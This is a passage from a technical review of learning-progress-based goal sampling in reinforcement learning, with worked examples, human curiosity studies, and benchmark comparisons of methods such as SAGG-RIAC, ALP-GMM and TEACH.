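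The guarantee fails when progress on a topic starts slowly. Suppose a student has eight hours, and each hour on topic A adds 5 points. The first four hours on topic B add nothing, and the next four add 20 points each. The greedy student spends all eight hours on A and scores 40, but spending them all on B would score 80. With only four hours, A is the better choice. The best plan therefore depends on how quickly each topic will improve later and on the time left, and a student who measures only recent progress knows neither. In problems of this kind, greedy choice can do far worse than choosing at random. Many goals in reinforcement learning resemble topic B, because an agent may need hundreds of attempts before its first success.

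Learning curves also connect LP to the learnability score $p(1-p)$. Ten and colleagues compare two common shapes in their review. If competence follows $c = 1 - e^{-\alpha t}$, where $t$ is practice time and $\alpha$ is the speed of learning, its rate of improvement is

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \alpha(1-c),$$

so among goals with the same $\alpha$, the one the agent is worst at improves fastest. If competence follows the S-shaped logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, the rate is

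$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \alpha\, c(1-c).$$

This is the learnability score multiplied by the speed of learning. Sampling by $p(1-p)$ is therefore equivalent to sampling by LP if every goal has a logistic curve with the same $\alpha$. A coin-toss goal violates that condition because its $\alpha$ is zero.

A logistic curve speeds up before it slows down, so it lacks diminishing returns, and the proof that greedy choice is optimal doesn't cover the curves on which half-learned goals improve fastest. The psychologists Dubey and Griffiths, whose theory the review covers, avoid this conflict by assuming that people are more likely to encounter again the things they have already encountered often. Each gain in confidence then counts in proportion to past exposure. On an exponential curve, which does have diminishing returns, the value of more practice becomes proportional to $-(1-c)\ln(1-c)$, where $c$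 is confidence, and peaks at a confidence of about 0.63. The assumption is plausible for people in everyday life, but much less so for an agent that chooses its own exposure, since frequent practice of a goal doesn't make the goal more important.

A real student doesn't know the learning curves in advance, so Lopes and Oudeyer used a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options and learns their rewards by trying them. The reward for studying a topic is the student's recent learning gain, which shrinks as the student masters the topic. They therefore chose variants of EXP4, an algorithm for rewards that can change over time. In their analysis, the best schedule moves from easier to harder topics and skips some topics when time is short.

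*Teacher algorithms for drl learners*, a web page by the French research group Flowers, extends the problem to deep reinforcement learning. A teacher program uses absolute learning progress (ALP) to pick training environments for an agent. The program treats the agent as a black box and starts with no information about which environments the agent can learn.

### The sampling rule and a worked example

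A simple rule for turning ALP into a choice of goal is

$$P(g) = \frac{\varepsilon}{|G|} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{ALP(g)}{\sum_{g'} ALP(g')},$$

where $|G|$ is the number of goals and $\varepsilon$ is a number between 0 and 1. With probability $\varepsilon$ the sampler picks uniformly, and otherwise it picks in proportion to ALP. If ALP is zero for every goal, the second term is undefined and the sampler has to pick uniformly.

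Sampling some goals uniformly lets the agent retry goals whose absolute learning progress (ALP) is zero, since they may have become learnable since its last attempt. It also reveals when the agent has forgotten a mastered goal, because that goal's ALP stays at zero until the agent tries it again.

The table gives the success rates of five goals in an earlier and a later stretch of training, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The last two columns use the same rule, one with ALP and the other with the learnability score.

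| Goal | Earlier → later | $p(1-p)$ | ALP | Share by ALP | Share by $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 4% | 9% |
| Improving | 0.30 → 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 44% | 30% |
| Out of reach | 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 | 4% | 4% |
| Coin flip | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 4% | 30% |
| Being forgotten | 0.90 → 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 44% | 26% |

Each goal gets $0.2/5 = 4\%$ from the uniform part. The ALPs sum to 0.40, so the improving goal and the forgotten goal each get half of the remaining 80%. Under the learnability score, the agent spends 30% of its episodes on the coin flip, as many as on the improving goal. A sampler that counted only positive progress would give the improving goal 84% and leave the forgotten one at 4%.

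ALP gives the improving goal and the forgotten goal equal shares, though the agent has more left to learn on the improving one. Colas and colleagues describe a variant by Akakzia and colleagues (2021) that multiplies ALP by one minus the success rate. The improving goal then scores $0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.10$ and the forgotten goal scores $0.3 \times 0.20 = 0.06$. With the same $\varepsilon$, their shares become 54% and 34%.

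Designers have also mixed random and progress-driven choice in other ways. In *Active choice of teachers, learning strategies and goals* (2018), a robot practises throwing a ball or placing it at different angles. It chooses both what to aim for and how to learn it, either by exploring on its own or by copying one of three teachers. In one mode, the robot chooses completely at random. In another, it picks a region of outcomes with probability proportional to the region's interest score minus the lowest score of any region. In a third, it picks the region in the same way, then aims close to the outcome on which it has performed worst. Subtracting the lowest score has the useful side effect of removing any apparent progress that all regions share.

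### Noise, delay and goals without a success

The table uses the agent's exact competence, but in practice the agent must estimate it from samples. If it estimates each success rate from $n = 50$ attempts, each estimate for the coin flip has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/50} \approx 0.07$, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.25/50} = 0.10$. The average absolute value of a normally distributed error is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8$ times its standard deviation, so the coin flip has an apparent ALP of about 0.08 on average, although its true ALP is zero.

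This is 40% of the real change on the improving goal. If the noise on every goal were its average size, the coin flip's share of practice would rise from 4% to about 16% and the mastered goal's to about 9%. The shares of the improving and forgotten goals would fall to about 35% each. With signed progress, these errors would cancel out over many measurements, but the absolute value makes every error count as progress.

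In general, a goal whose competence is not changing has an apparent ALP of about

$$2\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{\pi n}}.$$

The noise in an estimate of absolute learning progress (ALP) depends on the goal's learnability score. With few attempts, an ALP sampler therefore chooses goals partly by learnability, which again favours coin-toss goals. With 10 attempts per estimate, a coin-toss goal has an apparent ALP of about 0.18, almost as high as the improving goal's real ALP of 0.20.

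The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of attempts, so the agent would need 800 attempts in each stretch to get the coin flip's apparent ALP down to 0.02. Longer stretches also make the estimate more out of date. If the agent compares its last 50 attempts at a goal with the 50 before them, the difference describes its rate of learning about 50 attempts ago. A goal that gets 4% of the practice needs 1,250 episodes to collect 50 new attempts, and in that time practice on other goals may have completely changed how fast the agent is learning it. Ten and colleagues describe the same trade-off for human learners, whose estimates of progress are noisy and misleading over short intervals and take too much data and time over long ones.

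Goals the agent has never achieved are harder still, because their ALP stays at exactly zero until the first success. Even after the agent starts to improve, the sampler may not detect this. If competence has risen from 0 to 2%, there is a 36% chance that the next 50 attempts all fail.

Uniform sampling gives these goals some attempts, but fewer per goal as the goal space grows. With 25,000 goals and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, uniform sampling picks a given goal once every 125,000 episodes on average. The methods in the next two sections address this by pooling attempts from neighbouring goals, or by retesting and grouping goals that have no obvious neighbours.

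### Do people follow learning progress?

Learning progress began as an engineering idea, and in 2007 Kaplan and Oudeyer proposed that human brains use it too. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues tested this in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021) by letting people choose what to practise. In an online game, 382 participants guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked and saw at once whether they were right. The monsters came in four families. In the first, a single visible feature determined the food. The second followed the same kind of rule, but an irrelevant feature also varied. In the third, the hardest learnable family, the food depended on a combination of two features. In the fourth, the food was random.

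After 15 compulsory trials with each family, participants made 250 free choices. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test at the end, and told the other 186 only to play. The group preparing for the test spent 37% of its trials on the random family, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The others favoured the easiest family, which they chose in 33% of their trials.

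Ten and colleagues then fitted models that predicted each person's choices from the recent success rate on each family, from LP, or from both. They measured the success rate over the last 15 trials of a family, and LP as the difference in success rate between the two halves of those trials. The model with both did best for 71% of people in the test group and 74% in the other group, judged by a standard score that penalises extra parameters. Among people whose choices mainly followed LP, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought out low success rates. The people who sought low success rates spent more of their time on the random family.

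The study gives good evidence that LP improves predictions of people's choices, but weaker evidence that following LP made them learn more. A participant who happened to be good at the hard family would see progress there, keep choosing it, and appear to follow LP. The average weight on LP was barely above zero in both groups and varied widely between people, so many participants were probably indifferent to progress or even avoided it. The LP measure is also crude, since with seven or eight trials in each half, chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.2 in the random family.

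Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found similar results when they let people move freely between environments with learnable but noisy patterns. People tended to stay longer where they were making more progress. When they left, they preferred environments where they could expect progress and ones that looked new. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, had 102 four-year-olds guess where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game. The children favoured characters that were new to them or offered more progress, and those more interested in progress tended to learn better.

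Psychologists had long known that curiosity tends to peak at intermediate levels of knowledge. The 2025 review by Ten and colleagues covers seven theories of this pattern and concludes that the pattern comes from the pursuit of learning progress. This argument depends on the learning curves described above, so the pattern should disappear where learning is fastest at the start. Researchers have proposed several ways to compute LP and haven't agreed on one, so much about the mechanism remains open. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026) treats seeking progress, closing gaps in one's knowledge and feeling that one almost knows something as different modes of a single system.

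Large data sets from video games are consistent with players seeking learning progress but can't confirm it. Brändle, Wu and Schulz (2025), in *Leveling up fun*, analysed player ratings of about 260,000 levels of three games and found that players preferred intermediate difficulty in all three. In Super Mario Maker, where difficulty could be calculated from how many players finished a level, players also liked very easy levels, and preferred levels that were about as hard as the label suggested. The data don't include each player's learning, so they can't distinguish a preference for progress from a preference for moderate challenge. In a controlled experiment, 98 people guessed numbers produced by machines, some more erratic than others. They stayed longest with moderately erratic machines, as did a simulated learner that left a machine when its estimates stopped changing. In another experiment,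 people stayed longer where they could learn more, but also where they earned more points. Learning progress seems to be one motive among several, and what people enjoy may differ from what they would choose to practise.

All of these studies measure progress through changes in results or predictions. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, argue that people can also sense latent learning progress, which occurs before their results improve. For example, someone trying combinations on a lock fails every time until the last, but each failure rules out a combination.

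In their experiment, 175 students played alchemists who chose which of six potions to make and then guessed the recipe. Potions needed two ingredients or four, in the right order, which allowed 12 or 24 possible recipes. Feedback was always accurate, so a failed recipe was certainly wrong and one success settled the matter. For each potion not yet solved, the researchers measured the share of recipes left to try:

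$$LLP = 1 - \frac{\text{recipes tried}}{\text{recipes possible}}.$$

LLP is high when the player is far from the solution and drops to zero after the first success. For example, a player who has ruled out 9 of 12 recipes has an LLP of 0.25, while ordinary learning progress is still zero.

Over 144 free choices, the model that combined success rate with latent progress best explained an estimated 63% of players. A version that also included relationships between recipes best explained another 22%, and the model with success rate and ordinary LP 12%. On average, players preferred potions that they had not yet mastered but were close to solving. They needed an average of 17 attempts to solve potions that used the recipes of simpler ones, and 22 for a comparable potion that did not. Discovering one recipe could therefore bring another goal much closer without changing the success rate on it.

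The experiment's design favoured latent progress. Feedback was certain, the recipes were few enough to count, and players went from not knowing a recipe to mastering it in a single trial, which leaves ordinary LP little to measure. People learning to juggle, by contrast, improve gradually and can't work through a list of movements to eliminate the wrong ones. Molinaro and colleagues suggest artificial agents could use latent progress to detect improvement before their first success, which ALP cannot do. They also say their formula is specific to this task and an agent would need a more general definition. A robot arm with continuous movements, for instance, has no finite list of action sequences to count.

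## Estimating progress by dividing a continuous goal space

Many robot goals are points in a continuous space, such as a target position for a hand, or the height and spacing of obstacles on a track. A sampler that draws points at random practically never draws the same one twice, so no single goal has an earlier and a later success rate to compare. Samplers for such spaces therefore estimate progress on a goal from attempts at nearby goals, which are assumed to be about equally hard. It is difficult to decide how large this neighbourhood should be. A larger one contains more attempts, which makes the estimate less noisy, but it may mix goals the agent is learning with goals it can't reach.

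### SAGG-RIAC

In *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, Baranes and Oudeyer (2012) present SAGG-RIAC, an algorithm that divides the goal space into boxes, uses the robot's results to set the boundaries, and measures progress in competence. Part of its name comes from an older algorithm, RIAC, which divided the space of movements and measured progress in prediction.

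Competence here is a graded score, unlike the success probability used so far. For an arm that reaches for a point, the score is

$$C = -\frac{D(y_g, y_f)}{D(y_{start}, y_g)},$$

where $y_g$ is the goal, $y_{start}$ and $y_f$ are the positions of the hand before and after the attempt, and $D$ is distance. A perfect attempt scores 0, and one that covers three quarters of the way scores −0.25. If the hand ends up further away than it started, the score is −1. A robot can therefore show progress in a region before its first success there, which a yes/no test would miss.

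Each region gets an interest value from the last $\zeta$ goals attempted in it, taken in order:

$$\text{interest} = \frac{1}{\zeta}\left|\sum_{\text{older half}} C \;-\; \sum_{\text{newer half}} C\right|.$$

The interest is half the absolute change in mean competence, so it is 0.2 whether the mean rises from −0.8 to −0.4 or falls by the same amount.

At the start the whole space is one region. When a region has collected a set number of attempted goals (50 for the simulated arm), the algorithm splits it in two. It generates a number of random cuts, each at one value along one dimension, and keeps the cut with the highest

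$$n_1 \, n_2 \, \left|\text{interest}_1 - \text{interest}_2\right|,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of goals on either side. The last factor favours cuts that separate fast-changing areas from stagnant ones. The product $n_1 n_2$ discourages cuts that shave off a sliver with a few lucky attempts in it. With 50 goals, an even cut has a product of 625 and a 5–45 cut has 225, so the uneven cut wins only if it separates interest nearly three times as well.

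The robot then picks goals by the same three rules as the ball-throwing robot in the previous section. In 70% of cases it picks a random goal from a region chosen by interest, in 20% it picks a goal from the whole space, and in 10% it picks a goal near the worst-scoring one in a region chosen by interest.

Baranes and Oudeyer added two ways to get more measurements from each attempt. The robot also tries to reach intermediate points on the way to its goal, and it records every position its hand passes through as a goal it has fully mastered. Relabelled successes normally shouldn't count towards competence, but counting them is defensible here because the robot stores each movement with its result and works out new movements from nearby stored ones, so it can repeat what it did by accident. A neural-network policy isn't guaranteed to be able to do this.

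### The robot experiments

The first test used a simulated arm with 15 joints and a length of 50 units, moving in a plane. Baranes and Oudeyer compared SAGG-RIAC with choosing goals at random, choosing joint movements at random, and RIAC, an older method that chooses joint movements by progress in prediction. They ran each method 15 times and measured how close the arm could get to 100 test points.

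The results depended heavily on the size of the goal space. When it barely exceeded the arm's reach, both methods that chose goals beat both methods that chose movements, and SAGG-RIAC learned faster and ended up more accurate than random goals. When the goal space was 100 times larger, only SAGG-RIAC learned efficiently, because random goals were mostly out of reach. A rule that ended an attempt when the hand stopped getting closer to the goal also helped SAGG-RIAC. In spaces 400 and 900 times larger, it did worse than random joint movements. Baranes and Oudeyer concluded that a person still has to set rough limits on the goal space.

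They also tested arms with 7, 15 and 30 joints, using a goal space more than nine times the size of the reachable area. This time they didn't count positions the hand passed through. SAGG-RIAC had the lowest errors, and with 15 joints its advantage after 200,000 small movements was statistically significant (p = 0.002). With 7 joints, random goals did worse than random movements for most of the run, so setting goals helped little with that arm unless the goals were well chosen.

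In a second simulation, a four-legged robot with 12 joints had to reach chosen positions and headings, in a goal space more than 25 times larger than the area it could reach. After 10,000 trials, SAGG-RIAC had covered almost twice the range of the other methods forwards and backwards, and up to three times their range sideways. It also reached test goals more accurately after about 1,000 trials. A third simulated robot learned to drop the float of a fishing rod at chosen points on the water. It became more accurate than a robot making random movements, but Baranes and Oudeyer didn't test it against random goals, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the sampler.

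The only physical robot was an arm with 8 joints and cheap motors, whose movements were off by about 20%. The goal space was more than three times as large as the area the arm could reach, and after 57 goals it was choosing mostly reachable ones. The experiment had no baseline, so it shows only that the method can run on noisy hardware.

The simulated arm also shows a side effect of using the absolute value. The first cuts were crude and left small strips of reachable space at the edges of large unreachable regions. The strip gave such a region a high average score at first. As the arm tried more goals there and failed, the average fell, and the algorithm counted the fall as interest. The arm therefore practised almost only unreachable goals until further cuts separated the strips from the rest.

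### ALP-GMM

Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, brought the idea to deep reinforcement learning. In their set-up, the sampler is a separate teacher program, and each "goal" is a vector of settings from which a generator builds an obstacle course. Their method, ALP-GMM, has no boxes. It estimates the absolute learning progress (ALP) of each course from the most similar earlier one and then looks for areas where ALP is high:

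1. The teacher picks a vector of settings $p_{new}$, and the agent attempts the course and earns a total reward $r_{new}$.
2. The teacher searches the full history for the closest earlier vector $p_{old}$, with reward $r_{old}$, and records $ALP = |r_{new} - r_{old}|$.
3. After every 250 episodes, it takes the latest 250 vectors, each with its ALP attached as an extra coordinate, and fits a Gaussian mixture to them. A Gaussian mixture describes a set of points as a few overlapping bell-shaped clouds.
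4. It fits mixtures of 2 to 10 Gaussians and keeps the best according to Akaike's criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.
5. For each new episode, it picks a Gaussian with probability proportional to its mean ALP and draws the next vector from it. In 20% of episodes it picks a random vector instead.

The search in step 2 covers the whole history, so the closest match may be thousands of episodes old. This lets the teacher detect slow changes, including the loss of a skill the agent learned long ago. Covar-GMM, an earlier method in the same study, uses only recent episodes and ignores falling rewards.

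The weak point is that each ALP value compares just two episodes. Suppose the reward is binary, and the agent's competence was $p_{old}$ at the earlier attempt and is $p_{new}$ now. The two results differ with probability

$$p_{old}(1-p_{new}) + p_{new}(1-p_{old}).$$

If competence hasn't changed, this equals $2p(1-p)$, twice the learnability score. A coin-toss goal therefore has an average ALP of 0.5, and so does a goal on which competence has risen from 0.3 to 0.5. Averaging over a Gaussian doesn't remove this noise, because the absolute value is taken before the average. SAGG-RIAC averages first, so much of its noise cancels. The obstacle courses partly hide this problem because their rewards are graded, and on a hopeless course the agent earns about the same low reward every time.

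Portelas and colleagues tested ALP-GMM on a simulated two-legged walker that had to get past stumps, with the stumps' height and spacing as the two settings. They compared it with uniform sampling, Covar-GMM, RIAC (in a version that splits the space of tracks), and Oracle (a hand-made curriculum that moves from easy tracks to hard ones). They ran each method 32 times for 20 million steps, then measured the share of 50 test tracks on which the walker earned more than 230 points.

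For the standard walker, ALP-GMM mastered 39.6% of the test tracks, against 18.2% for uniform sampling. It also beat Oracle, which ended training on the hardest tracks while the walker forgot the easier ones. A walker with short legs did best with Oracle, at over 20%, compared with 14.9% for ALP-GMM and almost nothing for uniform sampling. Oracle is built with knowledge of where the easy tracks are, which is a large advantage when most tracks are impossible. A four-legged walker mastered nearly everything even with uniform sampling, which left little room for improvement.

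To add impossible tracks, the researchers raised the maximum height of the stumps but kept the test tracks the same:

| Sampler | Height up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALP-GMM | 39.6% | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Covar-GMM | 33.3% | 27.6% | 24.1% |
| RIAC | 32.1% | 23.2% | 20.5% |
| Uniform | 18.2% | 17.4% | 12.6% |

ALP-GMM lost the smallest share of its performance. Portelas and colleagues call it robust because its drop wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.12 at a height of 5), but results varied so much between runs that a real loss of five points could easily go undetected. The evidence that it beats the other samplers on these wider spaces is stronger (p < 0.02).

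The hardest test used hexagonal obstacles with 12 settings, two of which only changed the colour. After 80 million steps, ALP-GMM had mastered 80% of tracks and Oracle 68%, although Oracle led clearly for the first 20 million. No ALP-GMM run ended at 0%, but 16 of 25 runs with uniform sampling did, as did 8 of 32 with Covar-GMM and 5 of 32 with RIAC. The runs that ended at 0% had all mastered some tracks earlier, so their agents had forgotten what they learned.

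### The TeachMyAgent benchmark

Studies of this kind tend to compare a new method with only one or two others, under conditions that suit it. In *TeachMyAgent*, Romac, Portelas and colleagues (2021) compared seven methods and uniform sampling on the same tracks. They made five variants of the stump environment, each hard for the sampler in a different way: mostly impossible tracks, mostly trivial tracks, an agent whose network they reset twice during training, a scrambled space in which easy and impossible tracks lie side by side, and several kinds of walker and learning algorithm.

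They also varied how much the sampler knew beforehand. With low knowledge it had only the reward that counts as success, while with high knowledge it also had a region of easy tracks to start from. Goal GAN and Setter-Solver need the success threshold, and Goal GAN also benefits from an easy start. ADR, another method in the comparison, begins with a single track and widens its range whenever the agent succeeds at the edges. The table gives the percentage of test tracks mastered after 20 million steps, averaged over 32 runs, or 128 for the varied walkers. The first number is for low knowledge and the second for high.

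| Sampler | Mostly impossible | Mostly trivial | Agent reset | Scrambled | Varied walkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALP-GMM | 43.5 / 48.4 | 43.0 / 44.3 | 41.6 / 43.0 | 44.2 / 42.5 | 31.3 / 29.8 |
| Covar-GMM | 31.2 / 38.2 | 42.0 / 39.6 | 31.5 / 39.5 | 34.3 / 41.3 | 32.1 / 32.6 |
| RIAC | 20.5 / 25.2 | 21.3 / 22.1 | 34.3 / 37.7 | 38.3 / 37.7 | 26.0 / 25.8 |
| Goal GAN | 12.7 / 39.7 | 38.4 / 45.6 | 9.3 / 23.4 | 34.7 / 41.2 | 16.2 / 27.5 |
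| Setter-Solver | 25.3 / 28.2 | 35.5 / 33.7 | 33.9 / 37.4 | 31.6 / 34.7 | 25.4 / 24.0 |
| ADR | 7.8 / 45.3 | 22.2 / 32.5 | 21.2 / 39.8 | 17.0 / 17.0 | 15.6 / 32.3 |
| Uniform | 18.0 | 18.0 | 27.8 | 30.3 | 22.3 |

ALP-GMM was the best method overall and hardly needed the extra knowledge, while Goal GAN and ADR depended on it heavily. When most tracks were impossible and the methods weren't given easy ones to start with, Goal GAN and ADR did worse than uniform sampling. Goal GAN also did badly after resets, because it kept training its generator on goals that had suited the agent before the reset.

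RIAC uses no prior knowledge, so its two numbers in each column come from the same method and differ only by chance, by up to 4.7 points. Given that much variation, Goal GAN's narrow win over ALP-GMM on mostly trivial tracks means little, and so does Covar-GMM's on varied walkers.

Progress-based sampling clearly lost in two respects. After only 5 million steps, Goal GAN with high knowledge led on three of the five variants because it didn't have to spend episodes finding the easy tracks. Splitting the space into boxes also worked poorly in this benchmark. When most tracks were trivial, RIAC barely beat uniform sampling, while Setter-Solver, which samples by success rate, did far better.

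The second environment, Parkour, has six settings, including the water level and the shape of the ground. The sampler gets no information about whether it is training a walker, a fish or a climbing chimpanzee. ALP-GMM came first with 26.4% of test tracks, followed by RIAC (23.0%), Covar-GMM (22.1%), Goal GAN (20.3%) and uniform sampling (16.9%). Only ALP-GMM was significantly better than uniform sampling throughout training. No method got the climber past 1%, because none found the tracks where it could start learning. When Romac and colleagues removed the water and narrowed the range of terrain, uniform sampling alone got it to more than 6% in half the training time.

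Three of the four people who made the benchmark had also worked on ALP-GMM, which is a reason for some caution. However, the team tuned every method over the same number of settings and published the code.

### Why regions fail as dimensions grow

These methods need several attempts in every neighbourhood, and the number of neighbourhoods grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Halving each dimension once gives 4 boxes in two dimensions and 4,096 in twelve. At 50 goals per box, that takes 200 episodes in two dimensions and more than 200,000 in twelve, by which time the early results are out of date. The reachable share of the space also shrinks with more dimensions. If half of each dimension is reachable, so is a quarter of a two-dimensional space, but only 0.02% of a twelve-dimensional one.

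Searching for the closest earlier goal doesn't avoid the problem. Among 10,000 goals spread evenly over a square, the nearest neighbour of a new goal is typically about 0.005 side lengths away. In a twelve-dimensional cube it is more than 0.4 side lengths away, so the nearest goal is no longer a similar one. Gaussians also become hard to fit. With 12 settings plus ALP, a mixture of just two Gaussians with full covariance has about 200 parameters, which ALP-GMM fits to 250 points.

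Portelas and colleagues saw some of this in an artificial space with no real agent. The space consisted of cells, and practising in one cell for long enough unlocked its neighbours. In three and four dimensions, RIAC eventually fell behind uniform sampling. When the researchers added 10, 20 or 50 dimensions that had no effect, uniform sampling was unaffected, but RIAC wasted cuts on them and soon dropped below it. The Gaussian methods did much better, and ALP-GMM's good result on the hexagon tracks shows that it can work in twelve dimensions, although difficulty there changed smoothly with the settings.

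One remedy is to divide the goals by type before measuring progress. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer, 2017) organised the goal space into modules, one for each type of goal, and had a robot choose a module and then a goal within it. The robot learned to use tools in a real environment that also contained things it couldn't control. The researchers defined the goal spaces by hand, in terms such as the positions of objects, and somebody has to do that for every new environment.

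*GRIMGEP* (Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer, 2020) lets the agent form the groups itself when its goals are camera images. An image has thousands of pixel values, and the pixel distance between two images poorly reflects how similar their contents are. GRIMGEP therefore passes every image the agent has seen through a pretrained object detector, compresses the output, and clusters the results with a Gaussian mixture. It computes ALP for each cluster from the agent's past attempts and uses these values to pick a cluster. An existing novelty-based sampler then chooses an image within that cluster.

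The test environment had three simulated rooms, one with a television that showed random pictures. The agent could switch the television on but couldn't control what it displayed, so it could almost never reach a goal that showed a particular picture. On its own, a sampler that favoured rarely seen images directed 80% of its goals at the television and scored 0.15 on test images, where 1 means the agent ended up seeing exactly the right objects. With GRIMGEP, the television's share fell to 10% and the score rose to 0.48, averaged over 15 seeds. Choosing clusters at random also avoided the television, but the agent then rarely got beyond its starting area. Choosing them by learning progress drew it further out. The method works only as well as its detector, which Kovač and colleagues say limits it to realistic 3D scenes.

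### Progress in the value estimates

Newer methods often use a neural network to generalise between neighbouring goals. Value disagreement and ULEE's difficulty predictor, both covered earlier, use one to estimate how hard a goal is. *TEACH* (Chaudhary and Behera, 2026) uses one to estimate progress. Chaudhary and Behera note that ALP-GMM's comparison of two episodes suits graded rewards better than binary rewards with random starting positions, which agrees with the arithmetic above.

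Their sampler draws 1,000 goals at the start of training and gives each a confidence score, which is the average value that the agent's value network predicts for that goal over states in the agent's memory. A goal's learning progress is the variance of this score over the last 10 time steps, and the sampler picks each goal with probability proportional to its learning progress. Measuring progress this way requires no success counts or extra episodes.

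Variance, like ALP, doesn't depend on the direction of change, so goals the agent is getting worse at also get practice. Variance also grows with the square of the rate of change. If the scores of two goals rise steadily, one twice as fast as the other, the faster one gets four times as much practice. Random fluctuation in the value estimates also adds to the variance, regardless of what the agent is learning.

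Chaudhary and Behera support the method with a derivation showing that, for a small update, the distance between the old and new policies is proportional to the variance of the change in value estimates *across actions*. The sampler instead uses the variance of one averaged score *over time*. If the estimates for all actions rise by the same amount, the score changes even though the policy stays the same. The derivation therefore makes the method plausible but does not really justify it.

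Chaudhary and Behera tested TEACH on 11 simulated tasks: four for a robot arm (reaching, pushing, sliding, and picking and placing), four for a robot hand, and three mazes. The goals had between 2 and 15 dimensions. All tasks had binary rewards, and training lasted 1 million steps for the robots and 400,000 for the mazes. Over seven seeds, they report that TEACH learned faster than uniform sampling with hindsight relabelling, value disagreement, and two other samplers based on value estimates. They present the gains as learning curves without summary figures, so their size is hard to judge.

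Changing the number of time steps or smoothing the value estimates made little difference. Updating the sampler less often sometimes sped up learning, perhaps because the agent practised the same goals for longer. Chaudhary and Behera didn't compare TEACH with SAGG-RIAC or ALP-GMM, so it is unclear whether value estimates measure learning progress better than the agent's actual results do.

### Goals written as sentences

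All the region methods need goals with coordinates. SAGG-RIAC splits the goal space at a value along one dimension, and ALP-GMM needs to measure the distance between two goals and average many of them. A sentence such as "grow a carrot" has no coordinates to split, compare or average. Counting the words that differ between two sentences doesn't give a useful distance, since "grow a carrot" and "grow a lion" differ by one word but need very different skills.

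A pretrained language model can turn each sentence into a list of numbers, much as GRIMGEP's detector does with images. Those lists usually have hundreds or thousands of entries, which brings back the problem of dimensions. They also place sentences with similar meanings close together, even though such goals can differ greatly in difficulty. MAGELLAN adjusts the language model's representation during training so that the distances come to reflect what the agent can do. An older and simpler approach ignores distance and treats the goals as a list of separate items.

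## Estimating progress over a long list of separate goals

A sampler for a list of separate goals, such as Minecraft items or types of sum, can't use attempts at neighbouring goals to estimate progress on a given goal, so it needs an earlier and a later success rate for every goal. The three standard ways of getting these rates differ in how many extra episodes they use and how much transfer of competence between goals they detect.

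### Retesting, running records and groups

The most direct way is to retest every goal at intervals:

1. After every $N$ training episodes, pause training.
2. Attempt each goal $k$ times with the current policy and store the success rates.
3. Set each goal's ALP to the absolute difference between its new rate and its rate in an earlier round.
4. Choose goals by ALP until the next round.

Over $T$ training episodes, the number of test episodes is

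$$\text{goals} \times \text{trials per goal} \times \text{test rounds} = |G| \times k \times \frac{T}{N}.$$

If an agent is tested 50 times on each goal after every 10,000 training episodes, a million training episodes require 500,000 test episodes for 100 goals. For 1,000 goals they require 5 million, five times the number of training episodes. Each round of tests captures transfer to every goal since the last round, because the agent attempts all of them, including those it hasn't practised. The tests don't show which practice caused a change, and the sampler's estimates don't reflect the change until the next round.

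A running record avoids the test episodes by using the attempts that happen anyway:

1. For each goal, store the results of its last $2M$ training attempts.
2. After each episode, add the result to that goal's record and drop the oldest one.
3. Set the goal's ALP to the absolute difference between the success rates in the newer and older halves of the record.

This adds no overhead, but it misses any transfer to a goal until the agent practises that goal again, and then treats the transfer as new progress. Suppose the record holds 100 attempts, and practice with carrots raises the success rate on apples from 0 to 0.9. The ALP for apples stays at zero until uniform sampling picks them. It then climbs to about 0.9 over the next 50 attempts at apples and falls back to zero over the 50 after that. The sampler therefore favours apples when the agent has little left to learn about them.

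The third way is to keep one record for a whole group of goals:

1. Sort the goals into groups whose members should be about equally hard.
2. Add the result of every attempt to the record of the goal's group.
3. Choose a group by its ALP, then a goal at random within the group.

Records for five groups fill up far sooner than records for a thousand separate goals. But grouping relies on the crude assumption that learning transfers completely within a group and not at all between groups. If the agent learns half of a group while forgetting the other half, the group's average stays the same and its ALP is zero. Someone who knows the environment also has to define the groups. Gaven and colleagues call such groupings brittle and point out that learning a language goal transfers to goals with similar meanings, even if an expert put them in different groups.

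### Running records: Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning

Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, studied how to estimate progress from noisy scores. A teacher program chooses which task a student, which can be any machine-learning model, trains on next. The teacher's reward for choosing task $i$ at step $t$ is the change in the student's score on it,

$$r_t = x_t^{(i)} - x_{t'}^{(i)},$$

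where $t'$ is the last time the student trained on the same task. A single change of this kind is mostly noise, so they tried four rules for estimating the slope of the learning curve:

- The Online rule keeps a moving average for each task, $Q \leftarrow \alpha r_t + (1-\alpha)Q$, with $\alpha = 0.1$.
- The Naive rule trains on the chosen task $K$ times in a row, fits a straight line to the $K$ scores, and puts the line's slope into the moving average in place of $r_t$.
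- The Window rule fits the line to the last $K$ scores on the task, whenever they occurred, so the student doesn't have to repeat a task that is going nowhere.
- The Sampling rule stores the last $K$ changes in score for each task, draws one of them at random per task, and picks the task whose draw is largest in absolute value. A task with no history counts as having a change of 1, so the student soon tries it.

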